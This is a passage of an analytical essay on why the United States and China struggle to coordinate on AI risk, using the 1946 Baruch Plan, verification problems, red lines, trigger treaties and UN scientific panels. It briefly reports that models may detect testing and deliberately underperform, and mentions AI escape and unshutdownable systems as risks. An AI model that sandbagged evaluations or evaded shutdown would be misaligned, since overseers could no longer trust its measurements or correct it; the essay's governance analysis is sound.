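The incident also did not meet two of the five conditions that seem to help a warning shot lead to an agreement, because people disputed its cause and it did little harm across borders. It may be too soon to judge whether an agreement will follow. By early December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, slightly less time than governments took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions. But the drafters of those conventions had guidelines to start from, while the United States and China had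 yet to say publicly what counts as an AI incident.

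## Rivalry, verification and profit as competing explanations

If every government accepted the same AI catastrophe scenario, including the mechanism and the number of deaths, officials could stop arguing about which danger to discuss first and would probably find it easier to define an AI incident. But the US and Chinese governments would still not know what each other's laboratories were training. Companies would still have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in more capable models, and some leaders would still think the danger lies in the other side building the technology first. If these problems are enough to prevent an agreement, the lack of a shared scenario explains little of the difficulty in coordinating.

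Governments were in a similar position in 1946, when they tried and failed to bring atomic energy under international control. This is the hardest historical case for the strong claim that countries fail to coordinate because they lack an agreed catastrophe scenario, since everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

### The Baruch Plan

After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people came to see atomic weapons as a threat to human survival. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports an October 1945 poll in which 67% of Americans wanted the leading countries to agree never to use the bomb in war. That December, Stalin accepted an American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

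The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of the first detailed American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. He and his colleagues thought that inspections alone would not stop countries from cheating, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the system broke down.

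President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. On 14 June Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept most of the earlier plan but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order of the steps.

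| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs | Measures to check that countries are complying |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The journalist Peter Kihss (1946) called it "a historic agreement on major principles". But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

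### Inspection, sequence and trust

Only the United States had bombs, so each side's plan required the other to take the first real risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while American factories went on making weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that it would have to show both at once. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had arranged to check whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

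A fairer sequence would not have solved the problem of inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. In 1946 there may have been no form of monitoring that met both conditions. Inspectors would have needed wide access to Soviet territory to reassure Washington, and their findings could have served as a list of targets. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured using force to stop them from getting the bomb.

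Soviet officials took different positions in private and in public. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides in October that his country wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside". Weeks later, Stalin approved a public proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, suggests that he did so mainly to look reasonable. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, and Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb.

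Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was also collapsing. In February 1946 Americans learned that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets, and support for international control fell sharply. The two countries were also quarrelling over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the American government had given up hope of international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

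American officials were not very worried about an arms race either, because they expected to win it. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Groves told Congress that without an enforceable agreement, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but that knowledge could make an American official want to stay ahead and Stalin want to catch up.

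### How good a test 1946 was

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. In their view, better-informed officials and clearer proposals would not have changed the result. They say control might have worked in very different circumstances, for example if policymakers had been far more worried about an arms race. A more persuasive scenario might therefore have helped, though they treat this as a remote possibility.

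A defender of the claim could also say that Hiroshima was not a canonical scenario. It had a name, an image and a clear mechanism, but an atomic war in 1946 would have destroyed Soviet cities and not American ones. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power much, and he may have feared American pressure more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a supporting argument from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) adds that the Soviet Union had proposed something very similar in 1947, without success. The idea for the treaty and the picture of a destroyed city were therefore both available two decades early, but the balance of power had not yet changed.

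An AI system that escaped human control would threaten both the United States and China from the start, which makes it a better basis for agreement than the atomic bomb. But verification would be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that other countries can detect nuclear tests from outside, and that additional nuclear weapons add less strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating. They don't see the value of AI levelling off in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead.

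### How much cheating a scenario can offset

A simple calculation shows how fear of a disaster and fear of cheating work against each other. Suppose two states are racing to develop AI. If both hold back, each avoids an expected loss of 20 from a disaster. If one holds back while the other secretly continues, the first loses 60 because it falls behind. If the chance that the rival cheats undetected is *p*, the expected gain from holding back rather than racing is 20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or 20 − 80*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 25%.

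Now suppose a vivid scenario leads the state to put its expected loss from a disaster at 40. Holding back is then worth 40 − 100*p*, so the state gains from it as long as *p* is below 40%. Better verification can also make holding back worthwhile by lowering the chance of undetected cheating, as this table shows.

| Value of holding back | Expected loss of 20 | Expected loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
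| 35% chance of undetected cheating | −8 | 5 |
| 15% chance of undetected cheating | 8 | 25 |

The state should race if it faces the smaller loss and a 35% chance of cheating. Either the scenario or the better verification is enough to make racing the wrong choice, so a scenario can partly make up for weak inspections.

The calculation assumes that the state cares only about average outcomes, that a rival who would be caught does not cheat, and that one state racing alone is as dangerous as two. It also leaves out the cost of inspections and the state's own temptation to cheat, both of which would make agreement harder.

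The most doubtful assumption is that the scenario leaves the loss from being cheated at 60. A story about AI powerful enough to kill everyone also suggests that AI could give one country control over the others. If the scenario doubles both figures, to 40 and 120, the limit goes back to 25% and the scenario makes no difference. Something like this happened in 1946, when the destruction of Hiroshima made the bomb both more frightening and more desirable. A scenario would help more if it convinced governments that nobody, including whoever built it first, could control the technology.

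### Chatham House's structural barriers

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of binding rules to American and Chinese objections rather than a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate its companies at home whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Both objections would remain even if the two countries agreed on which disaster to prevent.

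They describe international institutions as too weak to overcome this. The UN cannot override powerful governments, and because it seeks consensus, it tends to produce rules that require little of anyone. Many countries without frontier AI are more concerned with getting access to the technology than with demanding limits on it.

Chatham House's last barrier, growing disagreement between governments about basic facts and whose evidence to trust, is closer to the claim. The paper argues that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk". But governments can share a basic assessment without agreeing on one scenario. For example, two governments could accept the same test results for a model while worrying about different disasters.

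The paper, published in March 2026, also described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers. Within months, attention had risen sharply, and the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI and agreed on a dialogue. Binding limits did not follow, which suggests that the structural barriers matter more than inattention did. This is only modest support, because a few months is a short time to negotiate a treaty.

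### The commercial stakes

Governments owned the bomb factories in 1946, but private companies build most frontier AI today. These companies have much more money than the agencies that oversee them. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and by October Fortune was reporting plans for as much as $740 billion by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. Regulators often have to rely on what companies choose to tell them, so a government might struggle to prove that it is complying with a treaty, let alone check whether a rival is.

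Companies have good commercial reasons to resist limits on their most capable models. DuPont could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, but an AI company that stopped at a treaty's limit would have only its existing models to sell, even though investors had paid for better ones. Companies may object less to a limit that also binds their competitors. American CFC producers came to favour international rules partly for this reason, and Amodei's proposal for leading companies to slow down together follows similar logic. The profit motive therefore better explains why a company will not stop alone than why governments have not stopped them all.

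Governments want the products too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states would like to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Oppenheimer's group hoped to do this by "denaturing" nuclear fuel so it would work in a power station but not in a bomb, but the method proved unreliable. AI poses a similar problem because a model that can help design a medicine may also be able to help design a weapon.

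### Leaders who expect to win safely

Some leaders seem to think that the outcome depends mainly on who builds the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to a New York Times headline they cite, he thinks a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing rivals. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

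A more frightening scenario can give a leader a reason to race if they believe disaster is less likely when their own country builds the technology first. Suppose they put the harm from a disaster at 100 units, and its probability at 40% if the rival builds the technology first but only 5% if their own country does. Building it first then reduces the expected harm by 35 units. If a vivid story doubles their estimate of the harm to 200 units, the reduction is 70. The leader would still prefer that nobody built it, but would hold back only if they trusted the rival to do the same.

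Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, because politicians and executives benefit from sounding confident. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders may be overestimating the risk of slowing down, and information about China's plans would do more to change their minds than another catastrophe scenario.

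### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, probably because of an AI crisis. They think a crisis can weaken vetoes and speed up decisions, provided governments have prepared with draft agreements, trusted experts and emergency powers.

Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, regulators understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. By contrast, the WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but led to few international rules. Chatham House says this is because no institution had the authority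 to write them. COVID-19 did far more harm, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines.

These examples are stronger support for the advice to prepare than for the idea that a crisis would end the deadlock. Basel III is not a treaty, and countries put it into effect through their own laws. It also did not require the United States or China to give up a possible military advantage. Governments have also reached agreements without waiting for a crisis, though they gave up little in doing so.

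A shock can even speed up an arms race. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 surprised most American military planners, and the United States responded by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. An AI crisis that seemed to prove a rival was ahead could have the same effect. Chatham House expects the best results from a crisis that harms all the major powers equally, but governments cannot choose which crisis comes first.

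### Whether fear would pay for inspections

A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that governments may refuse inspections because they do not fear the disaster enough, and that a shared scenario could make them willing to accept verification. In the earlier calculation, suppose inspections would cut the chance of undetected cheating from 35% to 15%. If the state's expected loss is 20, inspections are worth 8 to it, and it would race without them. If its expected loss is 40, they are worth 20, because they raise the value of holding back from 5 to 25. If the expense and exposed secrets together amounted to a loss of 10, only the government with the greater fear of disaster would accept inspections.

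Some historical evidence suggests that fear can lead people to propose and develop verification they would otherwise have dismissed. Without the shock of Hiroshima, the American government would hardly have considered handing its atomic plants to an international authority. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists who were worried about nuclear war invited American seismologists to monitor a test site.

Shared fear of a catastrophe has not always been enough to make governments accept inspections. Even after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the superpowers could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, though they had already accepted them in Antarctica, where there was little to hide. Their decisions seem to have depended more on what inspectors would see than on how frightened they were.

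The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence on the other side, because the Soviet Union allowed American inspectors onto its territory after decades of refusing. But Gorbachev's leadership explains this better than fear of nuclear winter does. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues more generally that political change inside a country can create an opportunity for arms control, because rivals become less certain how that country will behave. Rivals that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

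Timing is another difficulty. Public support for international control fell sharply in 1946, about six months after Hiroshima and before Baruch had presented a plan. Fear of an AI disaster could fade just as quickly, so that fear would help coordination most if governments already had a way to check each other's AI development without exposing their models and military secrets. The published US–China agreement did not provide such a method.

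## The drawbacks of a single scenario, and what could replace it

Even if governments could agree on one AI catastrophe scenario, concentrating on it would have drawbacks. The choice would affect which rules they wrote, how they reacted when forecasts changed, and how badly they wanted the technology for themselves. Other arrangements might serve some of the same purposes with fewer drawbacks, and governments, scientists and campaigners were promoting several of them in 2026.

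### Rules that miss the other dangers

Rules that governments write to prevent one kind of disaster may do nothing to prevent others. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war soon but is making humans more likely to start one, and that the familiar image of machines launching missiles draws attention away from this danger. The obvious way to prevent a machine launch is a rule that only a human may order one, but a president could obey that rule while acting on a false warning from an AI system.

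Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack make a broader version of this complaint in the CISAC essay that likens AI to nuclear winter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They object to the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war, because the comparison suggests sudden and total destruction. They argue that AI is already disrupting society through disinformation, polarisation and fake media, and that these disruptions set off others that are hard to predict. A government that prepared only for an attack by a superintelligence would have little reason to protect its elections.

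The comparison with nuclear winter describes this kind of danger well, but it is less useful to a negotiator. Nuclear winter has a single trigger, so governments know what to avoid even if they can't predict which harvests would fail. The disruptions that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe begin in many places, and most come from products people want.

Supporters of a single scenario can also answer that a narrow treaty can be expanded later, as the Montreal Protocol was to cover many more chemicals. But all of those chemicals damaged the ozone layer, so governments could use the same science and trade rules for each new one. An agreement on AI models that help people make pathogens would give governments practice in testing models, which would also be useful against cyberattacks, but they would learn little from it about mass manipulation.

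### When the estimate changes

A campaign that relies on one forecast suffers when the forecast changes, as happened with nuclear winter. AI warnings are vulnerable in the same way because many of them include dates. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, cites expert forecasts that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. A sceptic could call the earlier date a failed prediction, even though it was only the early end of a range.

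A precise scenario can also make smaller disasters seem acceptable. Researchers now study nuclear wars that might be too small to cause a nuclear winter. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked experts whether such work makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and whether any war could be relied on to stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, given that a small one could escalate. If a general believed that 50 warheads were safe for the climate, fear of nuclear winter would no longer deter a war of that size. Players in the threshold experiments cooperated best when they knew exactly where disaster began, but in real life a government could use the same knowledge to judge how much risk it can get away with.

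Scientists can reduce the damage from a revised forecast by separating what has happened from what might. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tried to do this in its September 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. The report distinguishes the evidence from possible future developments, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This position will be easy to defend if AI develops more slowly than expected, but it is much harder to turn into a headline than a prediction of catastrophe.

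### Fear of a decisive weapon

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack worry most that comparing AI to a nuclear attack will revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. A leader who believes AI can destroy everything at once may conclude that whoever controls it can also win everything at once, and that any delay risks total defeat. In a slow breakdown, no country could expect to win, because its own banks and hospitals would be failing.

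Governments could avoid this by choosing a scenario with no winner, such as the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But leaders can be convinced by such a scenario that AI will be immensely powerful and still trust their own engineers to control it.

### Who gets to choose the disaster

In an essay on AI risk and rivalry, which also appeared as the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), Dong argues that AI governance has reversed the usual order. Governments normally identify a danger and then look for rules to prevent it. With AI, Dong says, they design the rules they would like and then define the problem to match. A government's greatest success, in Dong's view, is to have everyone accept its definition as the "scientific consensus". If Dong is right, a search for one official catastrophe scenario would intensify the contest between governments, because only one definition could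 be adopted.

The diplomacy of 2026 partly supports this. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened the meeting and argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That description of the risk makes AI a matter for the Council, where France has a veto. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by Chinese and foreign experts, says that export controls and "technological blockades" are making AI harder to govern, and proposes a system centred on the UN. China is the main target of American export controls on AI chips.

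The governments and experts may still have been sincere. France would benefit from moving the subject to the Council, but AI may help people make pathogens all the same. Governments also argue over the wording of agreements unrelated to catastrophe, so giving up the search for a single scenario would not end the contest. Dong's alternative, in which "competitive governance laboratories" show which rules work best, has a more serious weakness. Countries can't learn by trial and error how to prevent a disaster that nobody survives, although they can compare ways of labelling fake videos and copy the best one.

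### Red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that parties agree not to allow. It gives negotiators something definite to discuss, which a scenario often does not. It also lets people with different fears support the same rule.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. The examples include AI control of nuclear launches, systems that improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

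Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up "independently" at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because people who attend workshops on AI red lines tend to read the same reports. The list still shows that experts from many countries can discuss limits without first choosing one catastrophe.

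The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. It had suggested that the UN panel write a brief on red lines, that governments endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the General Assembly or a group of willing countries open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The panel instead wrote its first brief about the Hugging Face incident. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification in September. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Governments would then have until late 2027, and the framework need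 not contain any red lines.

Lack of attention was not the main obstacle to coordination. At the General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. But support had fallen even for some voluntary commitments. The Singapore school of international studies RSIS (2026) reported that 40 countries had endorsed the document from February's summit on military AI, down from more than 60 at the previous summit. The 40 did not include the United States or China.

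Governments can also agree to red lines without changing much. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. Those members include governments that run some of the world's largest surveillance systems.

### Whether a red line is a known threshold

Cooperation in the laboratory depended on a threshold that players knew. A red line resembles that threshold, but governments choose it themselves, and crossing it slightly would usually cause no disaster. They would therefore have to punish violations, which requires being able to tell when a country has crossed the line.

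This is difficult if the line is a dangerous capability. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains why current measurements are unreliable. AI companies design most of the safety tests themselves, and officials mainly see the results companies choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers during training. It may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its actual ability.

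Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a further problem, which they credit to a researcher named Righetti. A model that scores low on hard biology questions probably cannot help a novice make a weapon, but a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones, but only until models can fail a test on purpose.

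Test errors leave governments room to dispute whether a model has crossed a red line. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are over the line. A test correctly flags 8 of those 10 but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 that are under it. Only 8 of the 17 flagged models, or 47%, are over the line, so a government whose company fails the test can plausibly call the result a false alarm. If some models hide their abilities and the test catches only 4 of the 10, the share drops to 4 of 13, or 31%, and the test misses six dangerous models.

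Governments could base the limit on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is much easier to count, but choosing the number is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds for regulation in proposed international agreements ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. The limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²⁴ within about three years and four months to keep out the same models. Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, suggest revising such limits as often as every couple of months. Governments would therefore have to keep renegotiating the limit, unlike Schelling's focal points, which worked because everyone could guess them without talking.

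Governments therefore have to choose between a red line that is close to the danger and one that is easy to measure. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch needs no numerical threshold, but outsiders would still struggle to check compliance. Red lines can give governments a common rule, but on present evidence they do not provide the known danger point that made cooperation much easier in the experiments.

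### Treaties with a trigger

Governments that disagree about how likely a disaster is could still sign a treaty that restricts AI development only if someone measures a danger. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

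A trigger mainly changes what governments want, because sceptics expect to lose less under the treaty. Suppose a country loses 20 units by pausing AI development but avoids a loss of 50 if the danger is real. A sceptical government puts the chance that the danger is real at 10%, and a worried one puts it at 80%. The table shows each government's expected gain, assuming the test never raises a false alarm.

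| | Pause now | Pause if an accurate test finds danger | Pause if a test that misses half the dangers finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical government | −15 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Worried government | 20 | 24 | 12 |

The sceptic rejects an immediate pause but accepts either treaty with a trigger. The worried government prefers the trigger if the test is accurate, and an immediate pause if the test misses half the dangers. Even then, it would sign the weaker treaty if the sceptic refused anything else. The governments that fear AI most therefore have the most to lose from poor measurement.

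This treaty would also be hardest to uphold once its trigger was met. The model that met it might be the most valuable in the world, and the country that owned it would have a strong reason to dispute the test or leave. A condition can also loosen safeguards. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without them.

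Some companies had promised to stop development if their models reached certain capabilities before safeguards were ready, but the agreement the United States and China announced in September contains no such condition. In November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A treaty with a condition for stopping development would need these methods, among other things.

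### Shared scientific assessment

Scientific panels address an earlier step, which is getting rival governments to believe the same thing and to know that the others have seen the same evidence. The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and include experts from the United States, China and Russia. They presented their preliminary report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. American and Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss this report as the other country's propaganda.

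The members serve as individuals, however, and the report reflects only their "broad consensus", so no government has to accept it. The panel also doesn't recommend policies. Even a government that accepted every finding could decide that restraint wasn't worthwhile, as governments have often done after accepting climate science.

A shared panel also doesn't end the argument over which danger matters. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose the Hugging Face incident for its first brief. They think the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle and neglected existing legal liability. This is somewhat unfair, because the panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. But they are right that the choice matters, because a panel helps decide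 which scenario officials think about first when it reports on one incident before all others.

The panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time there is enough evidence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. On this view, governments need to agree only that the risk is above zero, not on its size or how the disaster would happen. But lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires, and it doesn't specify whether governments should limit computing, license companies or do something else.

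The panel's next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute founded by the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. Guterres will have left by then. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) stress how much depends on the next Secretary-General, who will inherit Guterres's call for a framework within a year. Outside the UN, scientists meeting in Singapore in May produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agreed list of the most important problems for safety researchers. Countries can work on those problems together without accepting any limits on their own AI.

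### Rehearsing several disasters

Joint exercises could help governments predict one another's behaviour, which matters as much as a shared belief. In the earlier example of ten states, each would pay only if it was fairly confident that all the others would too. Officials who had watched their counterparts respond to several invented disasters would have some basis for that confidence.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a permanent Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as an AI model that escapes from its company but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, power and transport operators and government agencies would each submit a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between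 the plans, and would update the library after drills and real incidents. Participants wouldn't have to agree on which scenario was most likely, because they would be comparing responses instead of forecasts.

Plans are easy to write and ignore, so the proposal would have participants post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. That could work within one country, but no authority could collect a bond from the United States or China. Governments would also hesitate to rehearse honestly in front of a rival, since a realistic exercise would reveal which systems they could not defend.

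A modest exercise would avoid most of these problems and could fill a gap in existing diplomacy. The IAEA has standard categories for nuclear accidents, so officials in different countries can understand a report without debating its terms during a crisis. The United States and China have a channel for AI incidents but no published definition of an incident. If their officials worked through three or four invented cases together, they would soon learn which ones each side expected to be told about. Neither government's published text on the channel mentions exercises, and the registry remains a proposal.
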